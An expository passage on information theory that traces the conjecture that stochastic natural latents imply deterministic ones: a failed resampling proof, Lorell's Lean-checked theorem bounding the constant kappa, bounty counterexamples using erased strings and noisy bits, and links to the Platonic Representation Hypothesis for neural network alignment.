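Rounding works for a numbered coin, but the hidden bit behind a noisy telephone line has only two values, so rounding it means discarding it. A general proof has to cover both cases.

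### A proof in three steps

The post *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* turned a random latent W into a function as follows.

1. Discard the value of W and draw a new one, W′, using only X. If X = x, then W′ has the distribution P(w|x). Y adds nothing about W′ once X is known, so I(W′;Y|X) is zero. An earlier lemma was supposed to show that the other errors grow by at most a constant factor.
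2. Adjust W′ until it is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no further change lowers one of its errors without raising another. By differentiating the errors, Wentworth and Lorell found that such a latent has a special property. If two of its values can both occur with the same x, they give the same probabilities for Y.
3. Merge all the values that overlap in this way, and call the result V.

Merging values of W′ that give the same forecast of Y does not change the mediation error. Y depends on W′ only through X, so this error is I(X;Y) − I(W′;Y), and merging leaves I(W′;Y) unchanged. Merging also cannot increase the information X adds about the latent once Y is known. In the bathroom example, the mirror fogs at 16 temperatures, which all give the same forecast about goose pimples, so this step merges them into one value.

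After the merging, each x is compatible with only one value of V, so V is a function of X and H(V|X) is zero. Bob's uncertainty H(V|Y) then equals I(V;X|Y), because knowing X would remove all of it. The deterministic errors of V are therefore the same as its stochastic errors, and any increase in error comes from step 1. Wentworth and Lorell believed that the errors grew by a factor of at most 9.

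The lemma in step 1 concerned only the two redundancy errors, but they also used it for the mediation error. This works because each of the three stochastic errors measures the dependence between two of the variables X, Y and W given the third, so the lemma still applies when the variables swap roles.

### How resampling can fail

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had planned to try for the bounty, but the proof appeared first. They worked through it hoping to improve its constant, and after about twenty hours they found that the resampling step was invalid. With Lorell's help, they strengthened their counterexamples to show that resampling can increase the error by an arbitrarily large factor.

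A small example shows how the lemma fails. Let X and Y be bits. Both are 0 with probability 1/2, both are 1 with probability 1/2 − d, and X is 1 while Y is 0 with a small probability d. If both bits are 1, W is a fair coin toss. Otherwise W is 0.

Bob, who sees Y, would learn nothing more about W from X. If Y is 1, then X must also be 1, and if Y is 0, then W is 0 whatever X is, so I(W;X|Y) is zero. Alice, who sees X, would learn little more about W from Y. When X is 1, she expects W to be a coin toss, and she is wrong only when Y is 0, which rarely happens, so I(W;Y|X) is about d bits.

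Now redraw W from X alone. In the rare case, W′ is 1 half of the time although Y is 0. Bob would have thought this almost impossible, and if it happens, it can only mean that X is 1. With d at one in a thousand, resampling raises the total redundancy error from 0.0010 to 0.0047 bits, a factor of 4.7. With d at one in a million, the factor is 9.7, and it keeps growing as d shrinks. (Redrawing W from Y would do no harm here. But if one adds a second, independent copy of the example with X and Y exchanged, both choices are bad.)

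The lemma was plausible because W′ has almost the same distribution as W, but a variable with a similar distribution can still have much larger errors if it allows rare outcomes that never occur with W. Wentworth and Lorell later proved a related inequality with the help of a language model. Suppose Bob guesses a value of X from Y, then draws a value of W from his guess. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original distribution to the new one is at most the sum of the two redundancy errors. This limits how far the new variable is from the old one, but it doesn't limit the new variable's own errors, and Wentworth and Lorell could not repair the proof.

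Step 2 did not work on its own either. Wentworth and Lorell had already noticed in numerical experiments that some Pareto-optimal latents lack the special property, and that the argument needs one redundancy error to be exactly zero first.

By then Wentworth and Lorell had rewritten their paper around deterministic latents. The new theorems assume a deterministic natural latent from the start, so they do not depend on the failed proof. But the two lost their reason for thinking that this assumption excludes very little.

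### Constants, copies and computer searches

Gillen and Harwood then spent several months trying to prove or refute the conjecture, and reported their work in January 2026. They began with constants and copies of X or Y, whose best total error is the smallest of I(X;Y), H(X|Y) and H(Y|X). If the best stochastic total error were always at least a fixed fraction of this minimum, the conjecture would follow.

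This cannot work in general, as a reader pointed out. If Alice and Bob share one random number and each also has a private one, as in the dealer's game with a, b and c, all three quantities can be large even though the shared number has no error. A proof therefore has to find the part that Alice and Bob share, and cannot rely only on constants and copies.

The numerical evidence was more encouraging. For bits with even marginals, as in the noisy bit example, Gillen and Harwood computed the best random latent and the best function at each noise level p. When p is a quarter or more, a constant is the best choice for both. Below that, the best random latent has a smaller total error than the best function. The function's error is at most 1.82 times the latent's, and it reaches that maximum at p = 0.11, where the best function switches from a copy to a constant.

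They proved only that their random latent is a local minimum, meaning that no small change improves it. Yu's theorem about the noisy bit fills this gap by giving the smallest total error over all random latents.

Uneven marginals did not make the ratio worse. For three-by-three tables, one program searched for distributions with high ratios while another looked for the best latents for each distribution. The largest ratios clustered around 1.79. A few were higher, but only because the search for latents had stopped too early. Gillen and Harwood considered this moderately strong evidence for the conjecture, although the optimization became harder as the tables grew. They had no good leads for a proof, but suggested that an automated theorem prover might find one within a year or two.

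### Lorell's theorem

It took seven months. In August 2026, after about a month of experiments with language models, Lorell announced a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof. The theorem states that there is a constant kappa such that, for all X and Y with finitely many values,

min [I(X;Y|V) + H(V|X) + H(V|Y)] ≤ κ · inf [I(X;Y|W) + I(W;Y|X) + I(W;X|Y)].

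The minimum on the left is over all functions V of the pair (X,Y), and the infimum on the right is over all latent variables W, random or not. So some deterministic variable has a total error at most kappa times that of any stochastic latent. Kappa is the same for every distribution, however large the table.

This implies the original conjecture. If each of W's three errors is at most ε, their sum is at most 3ε, so the errors of the deterministic variable V sum to at most 3κε, and no single one can be larger than that.

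AI-written Lean code needs some tests before one can rely on it, as the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains. The code may prove a different statement from the one its author intended, perhaps because a language model added an assumption unnoticed. Before Lorell's announcement, another researcher had written a formal statement of the conjecture by hand. The researcher derived this statement from Lorell's theorem with a little connecting code, then ran the result through a stricter checker.

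### How large is kappa?

Lorell's first proof gave κ = 1771. Lorell thought the proof was too ugly for anyone to read, so did not write it out in prose, and expected κ to fall soon. In the discussion that followed, Claude Fable, a model made by Anthropic, lowered κ to 698. Further Lean proofs lowered it to 517 and then to 96.

Alexis Olson then combined ideas from Lorell and two other contributors into a new proof that kappa is less than 7. Lean checks this one too, and the proof comes with a "blueprint", a document that sets out the argument for human readers.

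Each pair (X,Y) gives a lower bound on kappa, because kappa must be at least as large as that pair's ratio. The noisy bit shows that kappa is at least 1.82. Lorell expected the true value to be about 1.84, a number that kept appearing in the tests. But contributors found pairs with higher ratios, first 1.948 and then 1.96, and some wondered whether kappa was exactly 2.

A computer proof using exact fractions and interval arithmetic established that a distribution built on a circle of 30 points has a ratio slightly above 2. When X and Y are both single bits, proofs on paper and in Lean establish that a factor of 2 is always enough. Larger tables can therefore require a larger factor, although searches over three-by-three tables had not found this. The true value of kappa is between 2 and 7.

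A nearly tight proof would have to identify which distributions make randomness most useful. If the true value is close to 2, a proof that yields 500 must be very loose somewhere and is unlikely to reveal them.

### What the deterministic variable keeps

The theorem compares the total errors of V and W but doesn't establish how the two variables are related. A few more inequalities show that V cannot be a good shared variable about something else entirely. Let T be the stochastic total error of W, and let V be a function whose deterministic total error is at most κT.

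1. W nearly determines V, by the earlier inequality H(V|W) ≤ I(X;Y|W) + H(V|X) + H(V|Y). The first term is at most T, and the other two add up to at most κT. So W leaves at most (κ + 1)T bits of uncertainty about V.
2. The information that W carries about the data beyond V splits into two parts: I(W;X,Y|V) = I(W;X|V) + I(W;Y|X,V).
3. Since V is a function of X and Y, the second part is at most I(W;Y|X). For the same reason, the first part is at most I(X;Y|V) + I(W;X|Y).
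4. Adding these up gives I(W;X,Y|V) ≤ I(X;Y|V) + I(W;X|Y) + I(W;Y|X), which is again at most (κ + 1)T.

W is therefore approximately V plus some randomness that has little to do with the data. In the card game, this was exactly true of the dealer's counter (W) and the color of the cards (V). With κ = 7, both quantities above are at most 8T. If W has a stochastic total error of 0.01 bits, replacing it with V loses at most 0.08 bits of W's information about X and Y.

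This also restores the guarantee about translation. Suppose Alice's concept is random, with a total error of 0.01 bits, and Bob uses any exact mediator. The inequality in step 1 applies to Bob's mediator as well as to W, so his concept leaves at most 0.07 bits of uncertainty about V. V has none of the private randomness in Alice's variable, but it keeps nearly everything in her concept that concerns the data.

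### Wyner's number as a guarantee

The theorem also quantifies the link between the two classical measures of common information. The best exact mediator has a stochastic total error of C − I, so some function V has a deterministic total error of at most κ(C − I).

If C equals I, this bound is zero. X and Y have only finitely many functions, so some function must achieve zero error, and that function accounts for all of the mutual information. This is the old result that K equals I whenever C equals I.

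When C is only slightly larger than I, K may still be zero, as it was for the line that makes one error in a thousand. But V does not collapse in the same way. Its entropy satisfies

I(X;Y) − I(X;Y|V) ≤ H(V) ≤ I(X;Y) + H(V|X) + H(V|Y),

because X and Y cannot share more than V and what remains given V, and V cannot contain more than they share plus what each is missing. So H(V) differs from the mutual information by at most κ(C − I) bits. A small gap between C and I therefore guarantees a variable of about the right size that both observers can nearly compute, even if neither can compute any part of it exactly.

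### When the bound is informative

A constant and the copies are always available, so the theorem adds something only if T is less than 1/κ times the smallest of I(X;Y), H(X|Y) and H(Y|X). It never adds anything for the noisy bit, where the best function is always a constant or a copy and its error is at most 1.82 times that of the best stochastic latent, far below a factor of 7. It also adds nothing for the point and the line, because no latent, random or deterministic, has a lower error than a constant.

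The theorem is much more useful when the shared part lies inside a larger body of private data. Suppose Alice and Bob have ten bits in common, except that each bit is flipped one time in a thousand, and each also has ten private bits. Using a constant as the shared variable leaves 9.9 bits of dependence unexplained, and using a copy of all Alice's data leaves Bob with 10.1 bits of uncertainty. Using ten hidden bits, one behind each noisy pair, gives a stochastic total error of 0.10 bits. The theorem then guarantees a function with a deterministic total of at most 0.73 bits. Copying only Alice's ten shared bits does better here, with a total of 0.11 bits, but the guarantee would be the same if the data were scrambled so that nobody could see which bits to copy.

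Two batches of coin flips show how much the size of κ matters. A third batch has a stochastic total error of 0.62 bits, so with κ = 7 there must be a deterministic function with a total error of at most 4.4 bits. For batches of 1,000 flips, a constant does better, at 3.88 bits. The constant's error is the mutual information between the batches, which grows by half a bit each time their size doubles, so the theorem's bound starts to beat the constant at around 2,000 flips per batch. With κ = 96, this would take more than 10³⁶ flips per batch. For both values of κ, the rounding that Alice can do by hand has a total error of about 1.3 bits, which is lower than the theorem's bound.

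### Many rounds at once

The penalty for avoiding randomness disappears if Alice and Bob repeat the same situation many times and V can depend on both of their full records. This follows from the coding argument behind Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran's genie.

The construction starts with the best random latent W for a single round and the records of X and Y over n independent rounds. It uses a list of about 2^(n·I(X,Y;W)) strings, each a typical sequence of n values of W. V is the position on the list of a string that fits both records. This makes V a function of the records, but its relation to them is almost the same as that of n independent copies of W. The choice of string now depends on the noise in the data instead of W's private randomness.

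For the noisy bit at p = 0.1, this lowers the best deterministic total error from 0.469 bits per round towards 0.269, the minimum for any random latent. The errors do not become small, since 0.269 bits per round adds up to 269 bits over 1,000 rounds, and neither observer can compute V alone. But the ratio of the best deterministic error to the best random error tends to 1, so the factor of more than 2 in the worst known case comes from having to handle each round separately.

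### Holding the mediation error fixed

Lorell's theorem bounds the sum of the three errors, but the sum may be split among them very differently for V than for W. In the noisy bit example, the best random latent has some of each error, while the only error for a copy of X is Bob's uncertainty.

The best choice of function also depends on whether one wants to minimize the total error or the largest error. Let V be 1 if both bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Its total error is 0.476 bits, slightly more than that of a copy. But Alice and Bob each have only 0.234 bits of uncertainty about V, and it leaves 0.007 bits of dependence, so its largest error is half that of the copy. V is therefore better than the copy if latents are judged by their largest error, as in the original conjecture.

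One contributor wanted a stronger theorem in which, for any W, some function V explains at least as much of the dependence, with redundancy errors at most a constant times those of W. Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, found that this is false, and the noisy bit is a counterexample.

Let W reveal Alice's bit with probability r and otherwise be blank, depending on an independent coin. The errors of W are

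I(X;Y|W) = (1 − r)·I(X;Y), I(W;X|Y) = r·h(p) and I(W;Y|X) = 0.

At p = 0.1 and r = 0.01, W leaves 0.526 bits of dependence and has a redundancy error of only 0.0047. A constant leaves 0.531 bits of dependence, which is slightly too much. Every other function has deterministic redundancy errors that add up to at least h(p) = 0.469, by the argument about the ring of four pairs. The qualifying function with the smallest redundancy error therefore has 100 times the error of W. In general the ratio is 1/r, which has no upper limit.

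Random latents have this advantage because they can mix strategies, which is also why the region of tension is convex. If W is a constant with some probability and a copy otherwise, adjusting that probability gives any trade-off between the two. A deterministic function can't mix strategies this way. With four possible pairs, there are only 15 distinct functions, ignoring the names of their values, so they offer only a few isolated trade-offs.

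Mixing gives no advantage if we measure the sum of the errors. A mixture's total error is the average of its ingredients' totals, so at least one ingredient has a total no higher than the mixture's. In the example, W has a total error of 0.530 bits, compared with 0.531 for a constant and 0.469 for a copy. This makes the sum a natural quantity for such a theorem, even if it is not always the one people care about.

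This counterexample fails if V is allowed slightly more dependence than W, by a fixed amount. With an extra 0.01 bits, a constant V qualifies whenever r is below 0.019, and for larger r the ratio is at most 53. The ratio still depends on the size of the allowance.

Another idea is to let V leave up to twice as much dependence as W, or some other fixed multiple. For the coin-tossing latent, this reduces the ratio to at most 2. But Wyner's hidden bit is a counterexample. Let p be 0.49, so that X and Y are almost unrelated. The hidden bit is an exact mediator whose redundancy errors add up to only 0.028 bits. Because it leaves no dependence, V can't leave any either, whatever the multiple. A constant leaves 0.0003 bits, so it doesn't qualify. V has to be a copy, whose redundancy errors add up to almost a full bit, 35 times as much. As p approaches one half, this ratio also grows without limit.

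The same example limits what one can gain by weighting the errors differently. Suppose mediation matters t times as much as redundancy, where t is greater than 1. Lorell's theorem still applies with κt in place of κ, but the hidden bit rules out a constant that works for every t, so the factor has to grow as mediation becomes more important. If t is large enough, leaving even 0.0003 bits of dependence adds more to the weighted error than copying a whole bit does, while the hidden bit's weighted error is still 0.028.

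### More than two observables

Many cases that interest Wentworth and Lorell involve more than two observables. One contributor, with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6, used Lean to prove a version of the theorem for any finite number of observables, with a constant that depends on that number.

With more than two observables, we must specify how redundant the shared variable has to be. The weak condition is that dropping any one observable loses no information about the variable, and the strong condition is that any single observable gives as much information about it as the full set. For example, a thousand flips of a coin nearly satisfy the weak condition for the coin's bias, because losing one flip hardly matters, but they are far from satisfying the strong condition, because a single flip gives little information about the bias. With two observables, the two conditions are the same.

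The first version of the proof unintentionally covered only the weak condition. The current version covers the weak condition, the strong condition, and every condition between them.

### Finding the variable

Knowing that a good V exists doesn't tell us how to find it. For small tables, one can try every function of (X,Y). Each function amounts to a way of sorting the possible pairs into groups, and the noisy bit has only 15 such ways. But the 21 pairs of the Fano plane can be sorted in about 475 trillion ways, and real data would have far more. Lorell listed a constructive proof, which would show how to build V, among the goals for further work.

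It can even be hard to find out whether the search is worthwhile. A small C − I guarantees a good function, but *Wyner's Common Information and the Common Entropy are NP-Hard to Compute* (2026) shows that computing C is NP-hard, so no efficient method works for every table unless P equals NP. The "common entropy" in the title is G, the lowest entropy of any exact mediator, so minimizing entropy instead of information is NP-hard too.

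Wentworth and Lorell planned a more practical search, looking through datasets for three measured variables, each of which nearly explains the dependence between the other two. The three stochastic errors are symmetric in X, Y and W, so any variable in such a triple is a stochastic natural latent for the other two. The errors are easy to estimate because all three variables are in the data. If the errors are small enough, the theorem guarantees that a nearly deterministic latent also exists, and they planned to compute it for each triple they found.

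The method finds nothing when X and Y have no good mediator that is also redundant. For such pairs, Wentworth and Lorell had made a stronger conjecture in May 2025, that there is always a largest variable both observers can nearly compute, whether or not it explains the dependence between X and Y.

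## A string that is sometimes erased

Wentworth and Lorell stated their stronger conjecture in a post titled *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*. Fix a tolerance ε, and count a variable W as redundant if I(W;Y|X) and I(W;X|Y) are both at most ε. According to the conjecture, every pair (X,Y) has a variable Ω that meets three conditions:

- Ω is itself redundant, with errors of at most cε.
- Ω captures every redundant W. Once Ω is known, X and Y give at most cε further bits of information about W, so I(W;X,Y|Ω) ≤ cε.
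- X and Y together nearly determine Ω, so H(Ω|X,Y) ≤ cε.

The constant c must be the same for every pair and every ε. Wentworth and Lorell wrote that a value of two or three would definitely be small enough. If ε is zero, the conjecture is true, and Ω is the component label J.

Unlike a natural latent, Ω does not have to explain the dependence between X and Y. The point and the line in the Fano plane therefore cause no trouble, although they have no good natural latent. In that example, every W has a stochastic total error of at least I(X;Y). Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran list the identity

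I(X,Y;W) = I(X;Y) + I(W;Y|X) + I(W;X|Y) − I(X;Y|W),

which turns this into an upper limit on what W can carry about the pair, namely twice the sum of its redundancy errors. A redundant variable there contains at most 4ε bits about the point and the line, so a constant captures all of them.

### Why a proof would have settled the earlier conjecture

The second $500 in the title was the bounty for the earlier conjecture that a stochastic natural latent implies a deterministic one. To see why one proof would have earned both bounties, let W be a stochastic natural latent whose three errors are at most ε.

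1. W is redundant, so Ω captures it.
2. Alice's uncertainty about Ω is H(Ω|X) = I(Ω;Y|X) + H(Ω|X,Y), which is at most 2cε. The same holds for Bob.
3. The dependence that Ω leaves unexplained, I(X;Y|Ω), is at most I(X;W|Ω) + I(X;Y|W,Ω). The first term is at most cε, because Ω captures W.
4. The second term is at most I(X;Y|W) + H(Ω|X), which is at most ε + 2cε.

Ω is then a mediator with an error of at most (3c + 1)ε, and each observer can nearly compute Ω, so it is a deterministic natural latent.

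One reader suggested constructing Ω by bundling all the redundant variables into one. Wentworth and Lorell replied that this works in the exact case. In the approximate case the bundle would need to be modified, because X and Y together can leave far more uncertainty about the whole bundle than about any one variable in it. Bundling fails for a different reason in both counterexamples below, where the redundancy errors grow with the number of variables in the bundle.

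### One rare failure that affects every bit

Grisha Pochuev posted the first of them as a comment under the bounty. Alice has a string X of n random bits. Bob's Y is blank with probability e and otherwise a complete copy of X.

Any single bit of the string is redundant with an error of e. Alice knows the bit, and Bob knows it unless his page is blank, so his average uncertainty about it is e bits. But if Ω is a copy of the whole string, Bob lacks all n bits when his page is blank, and the error is ne. If e = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the error is 0.001 bits for a single bit and 1 bit for the whole string.

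Pochuev claims that no other choice of Ω makes the conjecture true, whatever the constant. Suppose Ω's redundancy errors are each at most ce, and Ω leaves at most ce bits of uncertainty about each bit of the string.

1. Once X is known, Y reveals only whether the page is blank. I(Ω;Y|X) therefore measures how differently Ω behaves when it is. Blank pages have probability e and this error is at most ce, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Ω's joint distribution with X on those occasions and the overall one is at most c bits.
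2. Overall, someone who sees Ω can guess any given bit with an error rate of at most ce/2, by the Hellman–Raviv bound. A divergence of c bits cannot make a very rare event common. When the page is blank, the error rate is at most (c + 1)/log₂(2/(ce)), which tends to zero as e shrinks.
3. If e is small enough, Ω therefore contains at least half a bit of information about each bit of the string even when Bob's page is blank. That makes at least n/2 bits in total, and Bob has none of them. So I(Ω;X|Y) is at least en/2.
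4. If n is larger than 2c, this exceeds ce.

The argument never uses the third condition, so letting Ω contain its own randomness does not help. The argument also works if the two remaining conditions have different constants.

### How much this counterexample rules out

For any pair X and Y, a copy of Y captures every redundant variable W, because the information X adds about W once Y is known, I(W;X|Y), is at most ε by definition. The only possible problem with such a copy is Alice's uncertainty about it, H(Y|X).

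Here H(Y|X) is h(e), because Alice knows everything about Bob's page except whether it is blank. At e = 0.001 this is 0.0114 bits, whether the string has a thousand bits or a million. A copy of Y is also a good deterministic natural latent, since it mediates exactly between X and Y and Bob knows it exactly.

The counterexample works because h(e) is about e log₂(1/e), so the ratio h(e)/e grows without bound as e shrinks. The ratio is 11 when e is one in a thousand and 21 when e is one in a million. So Pochuev has refuted the conjecture as Wentworth and Lorell stated it, with errors that grow in proportion to ε. The example doesn't rule out a weaker version with errors of order ε log(1/ε), which would be just as useful for most purposes.

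Wentworth and Lorell had said they might pay part of the bounty for a counterexample, depending on how much hope it left for any similar theorem. Pochuev asked them to assess the argument by that standard, and no reply from them appears beneath the comment.

### Many separate failures

An earlier comment under the same post sketched a more damaging example, in which shared information is "toxic" because nobody can extract it without also extracting some private information. One such piece may be tolerable, but a variable that must include many independent pieces accumulates the private part of each. The commenter proposed many independent copies of the noisy bit as a concrete case.

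Alice now has n fair bits, X₁ to Xₙ, and Bob has Y₁ to Yₙ, where each Yᵢ differs from Xᵢ with probability p. Bob has h(p) bits of uncertainty about each of Alice's bits, and she has the same uncertainty about each of his. If we set the tolerance ε to h(p), all 2n bits are redundant variables, so Ω may leave at most c·h(p) bits of uncertainty about each.

This requirement is nontrivial only if c·h(p) is less than 1. Otherwise a constant would meet it, because uncertainty about a bit never exceeds 1 bit. For c = 3, the lines must therefore have an error rate below about 6.1 per cent. A larger c requires quieter lines, but for every c, some noise level is low enough.

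The commenter did not prove that each copy adds some minimum redundancy error. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran's results fill this gap by ruling out an Ω that keeps most of what it needs about each bit with redundancy errors near zero. Take a single noisy pair, and suppose a sequence of variables W had redundancy errors tending to zero, while each W left at most c·h(p) bits of uncertainty about X. The region of tension is closed and meets the third axis at I(X;Y) for the noisy bit, so the mediation errors would have to approach at least I(X;Y). By the identity at the start of this section, the information in W about the pair would then tend to zero. But W always has at least 1 − c·h(p) bits about X alone, which is a contradiction. So for a single pair, the two redundancy errors must add up to at least some positive amount r.

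This extends to n pairs by the chain rule, which splits the information in a long record into one contribution per round. Let Ωᵢ be Ω together with both observers' bits from all rounds before round i.

1. I(Ω;X|Y) is the sum over all rounds of h(p) − H(Xᵢ|Ω,Y,X₁,…,Xᵢ₋₁).
2. Ignoring Bob's later bits can only increase the uncertainty about Xᵢ. So each term is at least h(p) − H(Xᵢ|Ωᵢ,Yᵢ), which equals I(Ωᵢ;Xᵢ|Yᵢ).
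3. The same holds with Alice and Bob exchanged.
4. Ωᵢ includes Ω, so it also leaves at most c·h(p) bits of uncertainty about Xᵢ and about Yᵢ. Its two redundancy errors for round i therefore add up to at least r.

Ω's redundancy errors add up to at least nr, but under the conjecture their sum can be at most 2c·h(p), which does not depend on n. Prabhakaran and Prabhakaran use the same step to prove that the regions of tension of independent pairs add up.

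If each bit is wrong one time in a hundred, the tolerance is 0.081 bits. With c = 3, Ω may leave 0.242 bits of uncertainty about each bit, and Yu's formula for the noisy bit gives r = 0.028. Eighteen copies are then enough to force the two errors to add up to 0.50 bits, more than the 0.48 the conjecture allows.

This also disproves the weaker version that Pochuev's string did not rule out. Suppose the permitted errors were √ε, ε log(1/ε), or any other function of ε that tends to zero with ε. One could choose p so that the function allows less than 1 bit of uncertainty at ε = h(p), and then add copies until Ω's redundancy errors exceed any limit.

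In the erased string, all the bits fail together, so the only private information a copy of Y adds is whether the string was erased. With separate noisy bits, each failure is a separate fact that only one record contains, and Ω has to include part of each.

### Why Lorell's theorem still holds

This is consistent with Lorell's theorem, by which a random shared variable can be replaced with a function whose error is at most a constant multiple of T. Here T is the stochastic total error of a single W that has to be both redundant and a mediator. In the example with n noisy bits, each Xᵢ is redundant but leaves the dependence in the other n − 1 pairs unexplained. Because the regions add up, the best single W for all the pairs has n times the error of the best W for one. The theorem's bound therefore grows in proportion to n, and so does the error of the best function.

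Where a good natural latent does exist, the theorem in fact proves the conjecture. Let V be the function that it provides, with a deterministic total error of at most κT, and let U be any redundant variable. An inequality from the previous section, which bounded what W says about the data beyond V, never used the assumption that W was a mediator. So it applies to U as well:

I(U;X,Y|V) ≤ I(X;Y|V) + I(U;X|Y) + I(U;Y|X) ≤ κT + 2ε.

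If the three errors of W are at most ε, then T is at most 3ε. With κ = 7, V captures every redundant variable to within 23ε, and its own errors are at most 21ε. So counterexamples can exist only for pairs with no natural latent within a fixed multiple of the tolerance. Pochuev's string is such a pair because its best natural latents have errors closer to h(e) than to e.

### An older version with strings

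Chernov and colleagues had found the same obstacle for individual strings in 2002, in their proof that two strings may have no highest common part. They take n pairs of random n-bit blocks. Alice's string x contains all 2n blocks. Bob's string y contains one block from each pair, chosen by n coin tosses whose results are not included in either string.

Each of Bob's blocks is simple given either string, because about log n bits are enough to specify its position. Suppose some string z were simple given x and simple given y, and every common part, including each of Bob's blocks, were simple given z. The blocks Bob did not get could not be simple given z, because they would then be simple given y too. Alice could compute z from her own string with a few extra bits and use it to work out which of her blocks Bob has. This would give her the n coin tosses, which no short program can compute from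 her string, so z cannot exist.

Alice would need only n extra bits to produce a copy of y, while the strings share about n² bits of mutual information. The copy still doesn't meet the definition, which allows only on the order of log n extra bits, however much information the strings share.

### Measuring errors in proportion

The same is true of the noisy bits. In the example with eighteen copies, X and Y have 16.5 bits of mutual information, and a copy of X has a deterministic total error of 1.45 bits. Many people would call the copy of X a good shared variable, so the commenter who proposed the copies suggested judging a variable by the fraction of its entropy that is shared. By that measure, a copy of X does exactly as well as a copy of one bit, since Bob lacks 8 per cent of the variable's entropy in both cases.

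This repair would have to apply to what Ω may leave out as well as to what it contains. Suppose Alice and Bob share 1,000 bits, and Alice also has 1,000 private bits. The shared bits plus any one private bit make a variable that is 99.9 per cent shared. If Ω had to capture every such variable to within a small fraction of a bit, it would need nearly all of Alice's private bits, and only about half of Ω would be shared. If Ω may leave 0.1 per cent of each variable unexplained, the shared bits are enough.

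The commenter did not prove a theorem of this kind, and guessed that the conjecture might also have to be restricted to variables with a sparse, hierarchical structure, hoping that variables in the physical world mostly have one. Before finding the counterexample, the commenter had proposed a numerical test: train a function Ω to have as much entropy as the redundancy limits allow, then train other redundant variables to overlap with it as little as possible, and check whether Ω still captures them. Running this test on real-world data could show whether small private parts accumulate there as they do in the noisy copies.

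## Two networks trained separately

Real data rarely come with a table of probabilities, so researchers usually study what two neural networks have in common by comparing the vectors the networks compute. Suppose one network has learned only from images and another only from text. The image network computes a representation X of a photograph, and the text network computes a representation Y of the photograph's caption.

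*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that separately trained networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the hypothesis, the shadows are the training data, such as photographs and captions.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect convergence. The more tasks a network must perform, the fewer representations work well for all of them. If a best representation exists, a larger network is more likely to find it. Training also favours simple solutions, especially in larger networks, which leaves fewer ways to fit the same data.

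Training might select similar functions for these reasons, but it cannot change how much a photograph and its caption have in common. Each representation is a function of its input, so K, I and C are never larger for the two representations than for the photograph and caption.

### Counting shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues compare two networks using n photographs with captions. For each photograph, they find the k others whose vectors are closest to it in the image network. They then find the k captions closest to its caption in the text network. The score is the fraction of neighbours the two lists share, averaged over all the photographs. For unrelated networks, it is k/(n − 1) on average.

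Suppose there are six photographs, and each network represents an item by a single number:

| | cat | dog | horse | bus | lorry | tram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Image network** | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 11 | 13 |
| **Text network** | 0 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 13 | 14 |

With k = 2, in both networks, each animal's neighbours are the other two animals and each vehicle's neighbours are the other two vehicles, so the score is 1. With k = 1, the dog's nearest neighbour is the cat in the image network and the horse in the text network, and the lorry's nearest neighbour is the bus in the image network and the tram in the text network. The other four items keep the same neighbour, so the score is 0.67. The scores expected by chance are 0.4 for k = 2 and 0.2 for k = 1.

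Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models with each other. The models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks had similar representations, while those of weaker models varied more. They then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the score reached only 0.16, which means that the two lists of ten nearest neighbours had 1.6 items in common on average, compared with 0.1 by chance. They leave open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with large differences still to explain.

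### The argument from pointwise mutual information

Huh and colleagues also describe an idealized world in which contrastive learners would converge exactly. These networks are trained to tell related pairs of inputs from unrelated ones.

1. The world is a sequence of discrete events. An image is a one-to-one function of an event, and so is a sentence.
2. The learner sees pairs of observations. Some pairs occurred close together in time, and the others come from unrelated moments. It has to tell them apart using only the dot product of their two vectors.
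3. The best possible dot product for observations a and b is, up to a constant, log P(a,b)/(P(a)P(b)), where P(a,b) is the probability that they occur close together. This is their pointwise mutual information. If thunder occurs near lightning eight times as often as chance would predict, it is 3 bits.
4. One-to-one functions preserve probabilities, so a pair of images has the same pointwise mutual information as the two sentences about the same events. The image network and the text network therefore learn the same table of dot products, up to a constant.

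Two sets of vectors with the same dot products differ only by a rotation or a reflection, so in this world the two networks would arrange events in the same way. To test this on real data, Huh and colleagues derived representations of colours from how often the colours occur together, once in images and once in text. Both representations resembled the way people perceive colours.

The pointwise mutual information in this argument relates one event to another, such as lightning to thunder, not a photograph of lightning to its caption. The one-to-one assumption determines what the photograph and caption share before any network is trained, because anyone who has the photograph can work out the event, and then the caption. If there are 1,024 equally likely events, K, I and C are all 10 bits, and a copy of either observation is a shared variable with no error. The same would hold for two untrained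 networks with random parameters, as long as each gave different events different vectors. The argument adds a prediction about geometry, but not about which variables both networks can compute.

### When the photograph and the caption each lose something

Real observations are not one-to-one. Huh and colleagues note that language may not be able to convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that a belief in free speech is hard to photograph. They acknowledge that their proof fails when observations lose information or include randomness. For such cases, they suggest that representations will align up to a limit set by the networks' capacity and the mutual information between the inputs.

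The three measures take different values in a small example. Suppose the photographs show dogs of 32 equally common breeds. The caption names the breed nine times out of ten and otherwise says only "a dog". If we ignore everything but the breed, this is the erased string from the previous section, with five bits. K is 0 because the caption "a dog" can accompany any breed. The mutual information is 4.5 bits, and C is 4.93 bits. As before, a copy of the caption is a good shared variable, with a total error of 0.47 bits.

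Now suppose that one photograph in ten is also too dark to show the breed. The mutual information drops to 4.05 bits. The true breed explains all of the dependence, but in one pair out of a hundred neither the photograph nor the caption shows it, so the breed is no longer a function of the two together. As a stochastic latent, the breed has a total error of 0.90 bits. A deterministic latent that copies what the photograph shows has an error of 0.92 bits, so randomness hardly helps here.

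In this example, mutual information is a reasonable estimate of how much the two sides share. But for data like the point and the line, it would set an upper limit far above what two networks could both compute.

*Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment* (Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues, 2025) examines how alignment depends on the information that only one kind of data contains. When both kinds contain the same information, the results support Huh and colleagues. As each kind contains more unique information, alignment weakens and often no longer correlates with the networks' performance.

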